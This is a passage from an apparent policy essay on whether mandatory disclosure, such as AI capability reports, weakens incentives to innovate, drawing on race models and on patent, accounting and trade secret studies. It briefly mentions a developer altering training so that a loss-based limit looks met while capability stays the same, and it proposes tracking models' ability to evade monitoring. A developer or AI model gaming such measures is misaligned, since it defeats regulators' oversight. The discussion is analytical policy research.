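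His distinction exposes a gap in the argument for weakening the incentive. In the effort model, publishing a method cut the developer's lead from ten months to six, so the developer did less research. That slows progress, as supporters of a slowdown want. But if making the new system safe takes eight months, the developer could do that work without losing its lead only if the method stayed secret. A capability report that shortened the lead by one month would leave nine, which is enough time for the safety work, but it would also barely reduce the developer's research effort.

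### Knowing where rivals stand

Bostrom had already studied the closeness of a race in a formal model, published with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman in 2016. In the model, competing teams differ in capability, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. The team with the best performance always wins, and its level of safety determines whether the result is a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to races that the weaker side sometimes wins by luck. The paper is about states developing military technology, but AI laboratories face the same choice.

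The table gives an example, calculated from their equations, in which two developers compete and the better performer is certain to win. Capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and complete safety lowers a developer's performance by 1 point. Each developer regards its rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

| Positions | Chance of disaster if both positions are public | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own |
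|---|---|---|
| Leader at 1.5, rival at 1.3 | 80% | 25% |
| Leader at 1.5, rival at 0.3 | 0% | 25% |
| Average over all positions | 42% | 33% |

A leader that can see a rival just behind drops almost all its safeguards to stay ahead, while one that can see a clear gap keeps them all. A leader that knows only its own strength takes a moderate risk in either case. Disclosure is more dangerous on average here because close races are common and very risky.

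Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman likewise found that public knowledge of capabilities raises the risk when the competitors are bitter rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. In their main example, the two arrangements are equally risky when a lead equal to a tenth of the performance a developer would give up for complete safety gives it about a 65% chance of winning. If luck matters more, so that the same lead gives a smaller chance of winning, public knowledge is safer.

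Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two episodes from the Cold War. After the Soviet Union visibly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States hurried its own program and launched a satellite within four months. With long-range missiles, the Soviet Union only boasted, and the American Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. By the time the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented that buildup. These cases fit the theory, but they are a weak test of it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

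AI developers are close together and mostly improve on existing methods, which suggests a decisive race and favors secrecy, but a laboratory that comes second can still sell its AI system. If each developer in the example valued a rival's safe victory at 80% of its own, a leader 0.2 points ahead would keep all its safeguards. The theoretical model also compares full knowledge with none, whereas real laboratories hear rumors about one another. A mandatory report might sometimes correct an exaggerated fear, as an honest count of Soviet missiles would have done.

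### Disclosure as a way to cooperate

Disclosure might also slow the race by helping rivals compete less fiercely. In an earlier version of their theory, Boot and Vladimirov argued that this could raise profits and finance riskier projects. Their *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about projects that could make existing products obsolete.

The same mechanism applies when patent applications show firms what their rivals are working on, which helps them avoid direct competition, for example by specializing in different features. Suppose this raises a firm's profit on its existing product from $500 million to $700 million. A breakthrough that would replace the product and earn $900 million would then add only $200 million, instead of $400 million. The firm therefore invests less in breakthroughs and abandons them more readily. Its researchers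 expect this and don't work as hard on them.

Boot and Vladimirov tested the theory on the AIPA's early-publication rule. Companies more exposed to the rule began to mention cooperation more often relative to competition in their annual reports, and their markups and profit margins rose. There was also a substantial increase in the share of patents that built on existing technology rather than breaking with it. Firms with moderately promising breakthroughs patented less and relied more on secrecy, perhaps to convince their researchers that the firms wouldn't give up.

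Boot and Vladimirov measure cooperation indirectly, with an index based on counting words in annual reports. To test the index, they used the 2013 closure of four of the Justice Department's seven regional antitrust offices. The index rose for companies in the affected regions, as expected if weaker enforcement encourages cooperation.

If the greatest danger in AI comes from sudden leaps, such as fully automated research, this kind of restraint would slow the most dangerous advances. But it could just as easily discourage a new design that was easier to control, and customers would pay higher prices in the meantime. Capability reports alone would probably support less restraint, because test scores reveal much less than patent applications about what a firm is working on.

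### Pacing and antitrust law

AI laboratories have recently begun to share information to slow down together. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a measure of the company's progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure, called *loss*, falls as the predictions improve. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

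His figures were a revealing capability report. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A rival could learn from this that OpenAI had found something that worked, but not what it was. The same curve could help laboratories slow down together or lead one of them to speed up.

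Anthropic responded in kind. On December 4 its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve and discussed the weaknesses of loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes his three objections:

- Loss misses what a model learns later, when developers train it by rewarding good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
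- A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
- Developers might put more effort into the later stage of training, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that loss isn't directly comparable between OpenAI and Anthropic, because Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, which makes their loss per piece look lower. He suggests also tracking models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

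Joint restraint may be illegal. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but say antitrust law forbids competitors to do it collectively. The harm they allege is slower progress, which supporters of pacing see as the benefit.

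Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), and Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A leader does benefit if all the competitors agree to keep their current positions. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

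Self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Common rules could have the same effect, so firms have a selfish reason to support sensible regulation.

The plaintiffs also accept that the companies may ask the government to regulate AI. A law that required capability reports would give developers comparable information without an agreement among them. Developers could still use it to hold back quietly, as Boot and Vladimirov's firms did, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether they were being cautious or colluding. Prices might help distinguish the two, since developers that delayed a release only to finish safety tests would have little reason to charge more for the models they were already selling.

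## What earlier patent publication did to research spending

People who welcome a weaker incentive and people who fear one both assume that publication changes how much research firms do. The AIPA is the best available test of that assumption because, starting on a fixed date, it made most American patent applications public earlier, and the change was much larger for some companies than for others. One leading study of the law finds that research spending rose at the most affected companies, but another finds that it fell.

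### What the law changed

Before the AIPA, the patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which in 2000 took about three and a half years on average. It never published applications that it rejected or that inventors withdrew. The 18-month rule, which took effect in November 2000, made many of those applications public too.

Congress softened this in two ways. One was the right to royalties for use of the invention between publication and grant. This right doesn't help an inventor whose application fails, even though rivals have read the application. Still, Hegde and colleagues expect that without it, some inventors would have preferred to keep their inventions secret until grant.

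Congress also included an opt-out because critics feared that publication would hurt small inventors. Applicants can keep an application secret until a patent is granted if they certify at filing that they have not sought and will not seek a patent on the invention in a country that publishes after 18 months (USPTO, *Requests for Nonpublication*). In the law's first three years, applicants made this promise for about 88,000 of some 805,000 applications, or 11%, and later withdrew it for about 8,000 of those, according to GAO's *Patents* (2004).

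How much secrecy the law removed depends on which publication is counted. In the final version of their study, published in 2023, Hegde and colleagues put the reduction at about a year and a half. Valentine gets a similar figure, 16 months, for American publication of patents from the companies she studied, but only seven months for their first publication anywhere in the world. Many of these companies also applied abroad, where patent offices already published after 18 months. They could wait up to a year after the American application to apply abroad, so the foreign version might appear as late as 30 months after the American application. Rivals who already searched foreign patents therefore gained less than half as much time as those who read only American ones.

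Congress changed other patent rules in the same act. Seitzinger, in *American Inventors Protection Act of 1999*, lists longer terms for patents that the patent office had delayed, a new procedure for challenging patents, and a defense for companies that had already been using an invention commercially when someone else patented it. Hegde and colleagues doubt that these changes affected their results much. For example, fewer than 0.5% of applications a year go through the challenge procedure.

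### The Nobel laureates' letter and inventors' choices

In September 1997, MIT News' *Eight MIT Nobelists protest patent legislation* reported that 24 Nobel laureates had signed a letter to the Senate against S. 507, an earlier bill that also required publication after 18 months. The economists Franco Modigliani and Robert Solow organized the campaign. Eagle Forum's online copy of the letter, *An Open Letter To the U.S. Senate*, has 25 names, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson.

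The letter never mentions the 18-month rule, although economists now cite it as a protest against early publication. It first objects that the bill would weaken small inventors' protection compared with that of large multinationals, and would "thereby discourage the flow of new inventions". It then objects to the defense for companies that had already been using an invention, which the laureates thought would encourage firms to rely on trade secrets instead of patents. On that point they were worried about too little disclosure. The AIPA contained both the publication rule and a defense for earlier users.

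Small inventors themselves seem to have been less worried. In a 2015 study described in Georgia Tech's *Inventors choose to reveal their secret sauce before patent approval*, Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde examined 1.8 million patents filed from 1995 to 2005. Like Lück and colleagues, they found that about 85% of inventors who sought no foreign patent didn't opt out of early publication. Small American inventors chose secrecy about as often as everyone else. The secret patents tended to be the least valuable, which is odd if inventors use secrecy to protect their best ideas.

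This evidence has two weaknesses. Publication was the default, and inventors who were undecided about foreign patents had a reason not to opt out. The study also covers only granted patents, so it leaves out inventors who valued secrecy enough not to apply.

Some inventors may even have wanted early publication. Hegde found in other work that patents were about 30 percentage points more likely to be licensed before grant after the law took effect, perhaps because buyers could find them. Kadowaki and Nagaoka (2024), in *Early Disclosure and Patent Value*, add that publication establishes sooner who had the idea first, which helps the inventor profit from it.

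### A rise of 4%

Hegde and colleagues first looked at citations. They took 316,563 American patents, filed from 1998 to 2003, whose owners had also applied for European patents on the same inventions. The law changed the timing of publication only for the American patent in each pair. Because both patents describe the same invention, a difference in quality can't explain a change in the citation gap between them.

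After the law, the American patents gained 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years, relative to their European twins. Their first citation also came about 25% sooner. (Over the first three years they received slightly fewer citations than before, so the benefit took time to build up.)

American publication increased citations even for inventions that Europe was already publishing, probably because many inventors don't search foreign patents. Hegde and colleagues found a ten-year increase of 20.7% when they used Japanese twins, which few Americans could read, and 14.1% when they used European twins with the same method. Baruffaldi and Simeth, in *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, compared patents on either side of the law's starting date and also found an increase in citations. There is little dispute about this part of the evidence.

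But citations measure how much inventors draw on earlier work, and they could rise while research spending fell. So Hegde and colleagues also looked at the research budgets of publicly traded companies. For each one, they calculated how long the patent office usually took to grant patents in the technologies where the company held them. The average across technologies was 31 months, with a range from 19 months for a class that includes artificial flowers and wigs to 48 months for digital transmission. Companies in slow fields and their rivals lost the most secrecy.

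A company whose patent publication became about 16 months earlier relative to another's raised its research spending by about 4% more. Hegde and colleagues calculate that the government would have had to raise its research tax credit by at least six percentage points, for instance from 20% to 26%, to get the same effect.

The 16 months is one standard deviation, which measures how widely exposure varied among the companies. Much of that variation is probably between companies with patents and companies without them, because Hegde and colleagues gave every company without patents an exposure of zero. If half the companies had no patents and the other half all faced a delay of 31 months, the standard deviation would already be 15.5 months.

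This affects what the 4% means. For companies with sales above $50 million, the estimates imply that those with no exposure spent about 5% less on research after the law than before, other things equal, while those facing a 31-month delay spent about 3% more. The companies without patents may have cut back for reasons unrelated to patent law, such as the collapse of internet stocks in 2000. Hegde and colleagues found that research spending at the most and least exposed companies had followed similar paths before the law. That is reassuring, but the crash could still have affected the two groups differently afterwards.

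### A fall of 10 to 13%

Valentine left out companies that rarely patent, keeping 849 American companies that had applied for patents in at least three of the five years before the law. She counted a company as affected if its inventions had taken more than 18 months, on average, to be first published anywhere in the world. That gave her 652 affected companies and 197 for comparison.

Both groups cut their research spending relative to their assets, but the affected companies cut theirs further. The extra cut was 13% of the earlier spending level in the simplest comparison, and 10% after accounting for differences in size, profitability and other characteristics. Companies whose patent publication moved forward the most cut their research spending the most, as one would expect if the law caused the extra cuts.

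The largest quarter of companies did not significantly change their research spending, so the reduction came from the other three-quarters. These smaller companies also began to get fewer patents for each dollar of research, and later inventors cited their patents less. The largest companies' research became more profitable, and their market share grew. That looks a lot like what the laureates had feared, although the affected companies were not lone inventors and typically had assets of around $300 million.

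Valentine's averages give every company equal weight, so they don't measure the change in total research. The largest quarter of the companies in her sample held 78% of the patents. If they also did 78% of the research, and only the other companies cut theirs, by 13%, the total would fall by about 3%.

Valentine describes two unpublished studies from 2018 that found no change in research spending. Guo studied manufacturers in the industries the law affected most. Hussinger, Keusch and Moers compared public companies with private ones, though they did find that the public companies filed fewer patents and relied more on trade secrets.

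### Gains from rivals and losses to them

The two main studies differ in almost every choice a researcher could make.

| | Hegde and colleagues | Valentine |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Listed companies, with or without patents | Companies that patented regularly |
| Years | 1998–2003 | 1996–2005 |
| Exposure to the law | Usual delay in the company's technologies | The company's own wait for first publication anywhere |
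| Measure of research | Dollars, and share of sales | Share of assets |
| Result for more exposed companies | Up 4% | Down 10% to 13%, with no fall in the largest quarter |

The measure of exposure may matter most, because the law had two opposite effects. Jinhwan Kim (2019), in *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation*, found that the law encouraged companies to innovate by giving them access to other firms' science, but discouraged them by exposing their own business plans. In an earlier draft, which Valentine summarizes, companies that shared technologies with others gained and companies that sold competing products lost, with losses larger than gains overall.

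Kim and Valentine then published a joint study in 2021 that compared how long a company's patents had taken to appear with the average for its industry. A company whose rivals' patents had taken longer than its own stood to learn more from the law than it revealed. Innovation increased at companies whose rivals revealed more, and decreased at companies whose own information reached competitors.

Four imaginary companies show how the same firm can fall into different groups. The last column gives the measure Kim and Valentine used, the logarithm of the industry's wait divided by the company's own.

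| Company | Its own patents took | Its industry's patents took | Hegde and colleagues | Valentine | Kim and Valentine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 months | 40 months | High exposure | Affected | 0 |
| B | 17 months | 40 months | High exposure | Comparison group | +0.86 (learns more than it reveals) |
| C | 40 months | 20 months | Low exposure | Affected | −0.69 (reveals more than it learns) |
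| D | No patents | 40 months | No exposure | Left out | Left out |

Company B loses almost no secrecy, but can read its rivals' patents nearly two years sooner. Suppose that A, B and D each spent $100 million on research before the law, and that B now spends $110 million because it has more to build on, while A and D still spend $100 million. Hegde and colleagues' method would compare A and B with D, and show a 5% rise in spending by exposed companies. Valentine's would compare A with B, and show the affected company, A, spending 9% less than B. The two estimates have opposite signs, although no company cut its spending.

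Some real companies surely did cut back, since Kim and Valentine found losses as well as gains. But the example shows that Valentine's result doesn't necessarily mean affected companies did less research than they would have without the law. Her comparison group could also read the newly published patents, so her result doesn't measure any benefit that both groups shared.

Hegde and colleagues prefer their own measure because a company can influence how long its patents take, for example by hiring more lawyers. Their concern is reasonable, since Valentine's comparison companies applied for more foreign patents and asked for early publication more often, so they may have cared less about secrecy to begin with. But an average for a whole field can't separate a company's losses from its gains, because its rivals mostly work in the same field.

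Companies also took steps to limit their losses. Kim found that those with the most to lose began wording their patents to obscure information that competitors could use. In Valentine's sample, smaller companies sought patents in more countries, perhaps because American law no longer offered extra secrecy to companies that filed only in the United States.

Earlier publication mattered to investors as well as rivals. IESE's *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd* (2026) describes a study of 1,916 companies that did research between 1999 and 2002. Short-term investors bought shares in the companies most affected by the law before their patents became public, and many sold after publication, when there were more buyers. Long-term investors didn't change their holdings. The effect was strongest where informed investors could easily anticipate what a company was about to publish. Shareholders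 who want a quick profit may press managers to drop slow projects, so publication could also reduce research in this way. But the study examined share ownership, so it doesn't establish that managers gave in to such pressure.

### Spending, assets and the dot-com crash

Research intensity is the share of a company's resources that it spends on research, so it can fall even when research spending rises. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets spends $100 million on research. If its assets grow to $1.18 billion and it spends $104 million, its spending has risen by 4% and its intensity has fallen by 12%.

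Something like this may explain part of the disagreement. The affected companies in Valentine's study grew their assets by roughly 8% more than the comparison group did, though the difference could be due to chance. Growth in assets can't explain the whole disagreement, because she still found a 10% fall after allowing for company size.

When Valentine divided research spending by sales instead of assets, the effect disappeared. She attributes this to sales being much more volatile. That is reasonable for a period that includes a crash, since a company whose sales fall by half will double its ratio of research to sales even if its research spending stays the same. Hegde and colleagues found increases in both dollars and the share of sales, so their result doesn't depend on dividing by sales. However, their estimate for the share of sales is almost three times as large when they include companies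 with sales of $10 million as when they require at least $50 million.

Firm size doesn't reconcile the two studies very well either. If only smaller companies cut their research, a sample of larger ones should show a smaller fall or none. But Hegde and colleagues' estimate in dollars is about 4% whether they set the minimum at $10 million or $50 million, and many of Valentine's smaller companies would meet either minimum.

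The dot-com crash is harder to rule out as a cause, because the affected companies might have cut their research even if the law had never passed. Internet stocks peaked in March 2000, eight months before the publication rule took effect, and the patent office was slowest in some of the digital fields that suffered most. Companies in computing, software and electronics made up 39% of Valentine's affected group but only 23% of her comparison group.

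Valentine's result held when she removed the computer companies. She found no such effect when she applied the same method to the 1991 recession, and the affected companies didn't cut their spending on rent, as they might have done if they were short of money. But the average fall was no longer statistically significant when she allowed for year-to-year changes specific to each industry, or when she dropped the year 2000 in case companies had reacted before the rule took effect. In both tests, the smaller companies still reduced their research and the largest did not. Her finding about smaller companies is therefore more reliable than the headline figure of 10% to 13%.

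The crash could have biased Hegde and colleagues' estimate in either direction. If it hit companies in slow digital fields hardest, it would have hidden part of a real increase. If it hit internet companies with no patents hardest, it would have made the exposed companies look better than they were. Repeating the analysis with only companies that patent, and letting each industry follow its own path over time, would show which problem was larger. Applying Kim and Valentine's measure to the same companies would then show how much of any remaining change came from learning and how much from lost secrecy.

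Even that wouldn't give the effect on total research. The law applied to the whole country from one date, so if it led every American company to do 2% more research, or 2% less, a comparison among American companies would miss it. Valentine compared her companies with European ones and found that American research intensity fell relative to Europe's. But the crash was mainly American, and European companies could also read the new American publications.

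The AIPA probably redistributed research more than it changed the total. Companies with more to learn than to reveal did more research, and smaller companies did less. The evidence doesn't support the claim that earlier publication caused a general collapse in the incentive to innovate, but the law was a mild test of that claim. It brought worldwide publication forward by only seven months in Valentine's sample, and it let companies patent what they had to publish, which an AI developer filing a capability report can't do.

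## Whether the patent evidence applies to reports that earn no exclusive right

Research on the AIPA may understate what an AI developer would lose from mandatory reporting, because the developer gets no patent in return. The research may also overstate the loss, because a capability report reveals no method. Studies of company accounts and of a programming contest are closer comparisons, because the firms and contestants gained no exclusive right by disclosing. Changes in trade secret law that made secrecy safer allow a test in the opposite direction.

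### Five differences

| | Patent publication | Mandatory AI report | Effect on the loss of incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive right in return | Yes, if the office grants the patent | None | Larger |
| Choice to enter the system | The inventor decides for each invention | The developer must report, but may be able to redact trade secrets | Larger |
| Content | A method, in enough detail to repeat | Test results, or a full method if the law requires it | Much smaller for a capability report; similar or larger for a method disclosure |
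| Speed of the field | Usually public after 18 months, often in slow fields | Often public at release, in a fast field | Larger, unless publication waits until rivals have caught up |
| Number of rivals | Anything from none to hundreds | A few near the frontier | Larger for a clear leader, smaller for developers that are level |

The lack of an exclusive right matters most when a firm discloses a method. If the firm in the effort model had earned $150 million in royalties from a patent on its published method, it would have aimed for a 47% chance of success instead of 37.5%. A developer couldn't patent a test score anyway, so the lack of a patent matters for a capability report only because nothing offsets whatever small loss the report causes.

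Inventors also choose which inventions to patent. *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2019) cites a 1986 survey suggesting that inventors keep about a third of their patentable inventions secret. Suppose an inventor would lose $10 million by publishing one invention and $40 million by publishing another, and a patent on either is worth $20 million. The inventor patents the first and keeps the second secret, so a study of patent publication includes only the less costly disclosure, while a mandate without redactions would cover both.

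Letting firms choose what to disclose can affect innovation even when rivals learn the same things either way. Lucas Mahieux of Tilburg University describes a model that shows this in *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. In the model, managers who care about the current share price avoid a risky new method if they would have to report its failure. They innovate more if they can keep quiet about failures. Rivals still learn from the successes, because managers announce those anyway. By this argument, a law that made AI developers report disappointing training runs would discourage experiments more than one that covered only released models.

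The content of the report has the opposite effect for capability reports, where it is probably the biggest of the five differences, but not for method disclosures. Ganglmair and Reimers mention legal scholars who doubt how much patents teach, including one who suggests that engineers may avoid reading them for strategic reasons. A training recipe with working code could easily be more useful to a rival than a typical patent.

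A developer that reports an advance can lose only the part of its lead that remains when the report is published. If rivals need ten months to match the advance, the developer loses nothing from a description published after 18 months. Publication at release might shorten its lead by four months, or 40%. The same four months would be only about 3% of a drug company's ten-year lead.

Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, point out that a firm in a crowded market already earns little from its secrets. A firm without competitors has more to lose from disclosure and nobody to learn from. Frontier AI lies between these cases, though a developer far ahead of the others would be in much the same position as the firm without competitors.

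### Company accounts in Europe

Company accounts are more like capability reports than patents are. A rival can learn from them that a product is profitable, but not how to make it. Rivals do read them. Breuer and colleagues cite a survey of private European companies in which 48% said they had downloaded a competitor's accounts.

European Union rules require every limited-liability company to publish full accounts, including a report on its strategy, risks and research, but each country can exempt smaller private companies. For many years, the limits for this exemption were around €4 million in assets, €8 million in sales and 50 employees. In many countries, exempt companies publish only a shortened balance sheet.

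An exemption for companies with fewer than 50 employees covers most of an industry of small workshops but little of an industry of large factories. Breuer and colleagues used such differences across up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018. They applied each country's exemption limits to the typical European mix of company sizes in an industry, so that the growth of a country's own companies couldn't distort the comparison. Their data on innovation came mainly from confidential surveys.

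Where the rules covered ten percentage points more of an industry's companies, the share of companies that innovated, which averaged 38%, was 1.8 points lower. The average company spent 16% less on innovation, but the industry's total spending was no lower.

The 16% figure makes the fall in spending look larger than it is, because Breuer and colleagues averaged the logarithms of companies' spending, which gives a lot of weight to small companies that stop altogether. Suppose that 38 of every 100 companies spend €20,000 each, and 1.8 of those 38 stop. Total spending falls by about 5%, but the average of logarithms shows a fall of about 16%. A modest increase by a few big companies would replace the lost money.

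Companies with at least 250 employees did increase their total spending. Breuer and colleagues conclude that the rules concentrated innovation in fewer, mostly larger companies, but they can't tell why. Large companies may be better at using what they read. Or they may have gained because they always had to report, so stricter rules let them read more of their small competitors' accounts without adding to their own duties.

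The American AI laws do the opposite, placing most of their duties on the largest developers. If the European shift happened because large companies had no new duties, AI laws should benefit smaller developers, which can read the reports without having to write any. If it happened because large companies had the money to act on what they read, the leading AI developers might still gain the most from one another's reports.

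The surveys count any product or process that is new to the company, even if competitors already have it, which is one objection to applying these results to AI. But the losses went beyond trivial changes. The same ten-point increase in coverage reduced the number of companies with innovations new to their country by 10%. It also reduced innovations that companies had developed themselves, but it did not reduce imitations.

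Breuer and colleagues also studied Germany, which had barely enforced the rules until 2007. Only 5% to 10% of companies had complied. After a reform, the figure rose above 90%, and more than 900,000 companies' accounts became public for the first time. The reform didn't apply to firms whose owners had unlimited liability, so it affected some local markets more than others. Innovation fell in the more affected markets, and this time total local spending fell too.

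The fall was larger in markets with few firms, where small companies without local competitors often stopped innovating. Profit margins and sales from products new to the market also fell, which suggests that competitors and customers had used the information. The financial crisis began at about the same time, but the companies more affected by the reform reported less trouble financing innovation, so a credit shortage is an unlikely explanation.

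The German result is a better guide to reports on unreleased AI models than on released ones, because anyone can test a released model, whereas a private company's profits are hard to discover without its accounts. For example, if a developer had quietly automated much of its research, its first public report on this would reveal an advantage that competitors might not have suspected.

### More detail from companies that already report

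The leading AI developers already publish test results, so a law requiring more of them might have a milder effect. Azinovic-Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Patenting Under Financial Disclosure Mandates*, studied a comparable change for companies listed on American stock exchanges. ASC 606, an accounting rule announced in 2014, required these companies to break down their revenue in more detail from 2018, for instance by product or region. The manufacturer 3M reported three broad segments in 1997 and 27 lines of products and services in 2019.

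Azinovic-Yang and colleagues compared 561 companies that began to give more detail with 247 that didn't. After the announcement, those giving more detail filed about 12% more patents than the others, but their research spending didn't change significantly. Later patents cited their new patents about 11% less, or 7% less after allowing for lasting differences between companies. An older, less detailed rule on business segments raised patent applications by about 5%.

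Azinovic-Yang and colleagues explain this with a model in which competitors look for profitable markets. Once competitors can see which products sell well, an unpatented idea is less safe, so companies patent ideas they would previously have left unpatented. The increase in patents then mostly reflects a change in how companies protect their ideas, but anyone who used patents to measure innovation would conclude that disclosure had increased innovation.

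The comparison is weaker because the two groups differ in what they turned out to disclose. A company with only one product may have had nothing to break down, and its patenting might have developed differently anyway. This is less of a worry because patenting in the two groups followed similar paths before the announcement.

AI developers would find it harder to respond to a reporting law with patents, because they could seldom tell whether a rival was using a patented training technique. They are more like the companies in the study that relied heavily on trade secrets, whose patenting rose less. They might instead restrict access to their research or write vaguer reports.

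The American result is more reassuring than the European one, but the two are compatible because the European rules often exposed a small company's business for the first time, while ASC 606 added detail about large companies that investors and competitors already followed. Another set of scores for a released model is like the detail added under ASC 606.

### A contest with open and secret code

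Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested the disclosure of methods directly in a two-week contest on TopCoder, a programming competition platform. Contestants tried to write a faster and more accurate program for Harvard Medical School to analyze gene sequences. Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided 733 people into three groups with similar skills, and each group competed for its own $2,000 in prizes.

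In one group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In another, everyone in the group could see each program as soon as it was submitted, and half the prize money went to people whose code the winners said they had used. The third group kept its code secret for the first week and then shared it. Competitors could see one another's scores and rankings even when the code was secret.

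| | Code secret until the end | Code open from the second week | Code open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Open code reduced effort but improved the result. Active competitors reported working an average of 10.0 hours when the code was open throughout and 14.1 when it was secret. If those who answered the survey were typical, the open group did about half as much work in total and still wrote the best program. Of the open group's 33 active members, 30 looked at other people's code, and they opened about 34 programs each.

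Critics of disclosure could cite the fall in effort, and supporters could cite the better program. Critics might add that when people try fewer approaches, they are less likely to find an unexpected one. In this contest the open group settled on approaches that worked well, but on a harder problem everyone might copy an early solution and miss a better one.

Boudreau and Lakhani caution that their result on quality may not hold elsewhere. Each rule was tested on only one group, so one brilliant competitor could have changed the best score. The contest also gave a share of the prize money to people whose code proved useful, which an AI mandate would not do. A first attempt took hours, whereas a new training method may take months and a great deal of computing power. A firm is more likely to abandon a project that expensive than a hobbyist is to skip a few hours of programming.

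All three groups saw the scores, so the contest can't measure the effect of a capability report. It does show that 46 people were willing to compete when their scores were public and their methods were secret. The group that opened its code after a week kept nearly as many competitors and beat the secret group's best score, which is modest evidence for delaying the publication of methods instead of requiring it at once.

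### When secrecy became safer

If forced publication weakens the incentive to do research, better protection for secrets should strengthen it. Nearly every American state has since adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law first published in 1979. Adoption usually strengthened protection, for example by no longer requiring an owner to use a secret continuously in business.

In *Law and Innovation* (2017), the economist Ivan Png compared companies as the states adopted the act. He found that research spending rose by 3.2% at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1% at the average maker of computers and office equipment, but did not change significantly among makers of soaps and cleaners or of industrial machinery. This supports the critics of disclosure, at least for large and high-technology companies.

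The act also made companies less willing to publish. In *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), Png found that 793 companies filed 38.6% fewer patents a year after the change, though the effect later faded. He suggests that companies quickly switched from patents to secrecy, and more slowly brought out new products that needed patents.

The 38.6% estimate is probably much too high as an average. A simpler comparison gives about 7%, which could be due to chance. Png got the larger figure by using three unrelated model laws, including one on the legal definition of death, to predict how much the trade secrets act would affect each company. This guards against bias if states adopted the act for reasons connected with patenting, but it gives extra weight to companies in states that adopted all these laws at around the same time.

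Ganglmair and Reimers, using 1.45 million patents, found that the average strengthening of trade secret law reduced patenting by only about 2.3%. They were mainly interested in which inventions companies stopped patenting, so they separated patents that covered a process, such as a way of making a chemical, from those that covered only a product. They estimated that the average change in the law reduced process patents by about 5% and product patents by less than 1%. Processes are easier to keep secret than products, as are AI training techniques.

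Stronger secrecy therefore encourages the first invention but leaves later inventors less to build on. Suppose it raises the number of first inventions from 100 to 103 but cuts the number that become public from 50 to 47.5. If only public inventions lead to others, stronger secrecy increases the total only if each public invention leads to fewer than 1.2 others. Ganglmair and Reimers can't observe secret inventions, so they study this trade-off with simulations. They conclude that the gain from stronger secrecy is most likely to outweigh the loss in industries where inventors seldom build on one another's work. AI isn't such an industry, since developers routinely adapt one another's techniques.

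Other research also finds harm from secrecy. Wang (2023) estimates that companies gained 27% to 51% less technological knowledge from peers in states that had adopted the act than from peers elsewhere. In *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay found that innovation suffered under a legal doctrine that lets employers restrict an inventor's move to a new job if the inventor would "inevitably disclose" trade secrets there. However, they measured innovation by inventors' patents, and Png's work suggests that companies may file fewer patents simply because they are keeping more secrets.

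A law that forced AI developers to publish their methods would go further than repealing the trade secrets act. The act mainly made it easier to sue people who took or leaked a secret, and companies without it could still restrict access to their secrets. Compulsory publication would end the secrecy altogether, so the loss of research could be well above 3%.

### Which findings carry over

| Finding | AI method disclosures | AI capability reports |
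|---|---|---|
| Inventors build more on patents that become public sooner | Applies | Doesn't apply, because a score gives them little to build on |
| The AIPA probably redistributed research more than it changed the total | Doesn't apply, because inventors had chosen to seek patents | Doesn't apply, because patents reveal methods |
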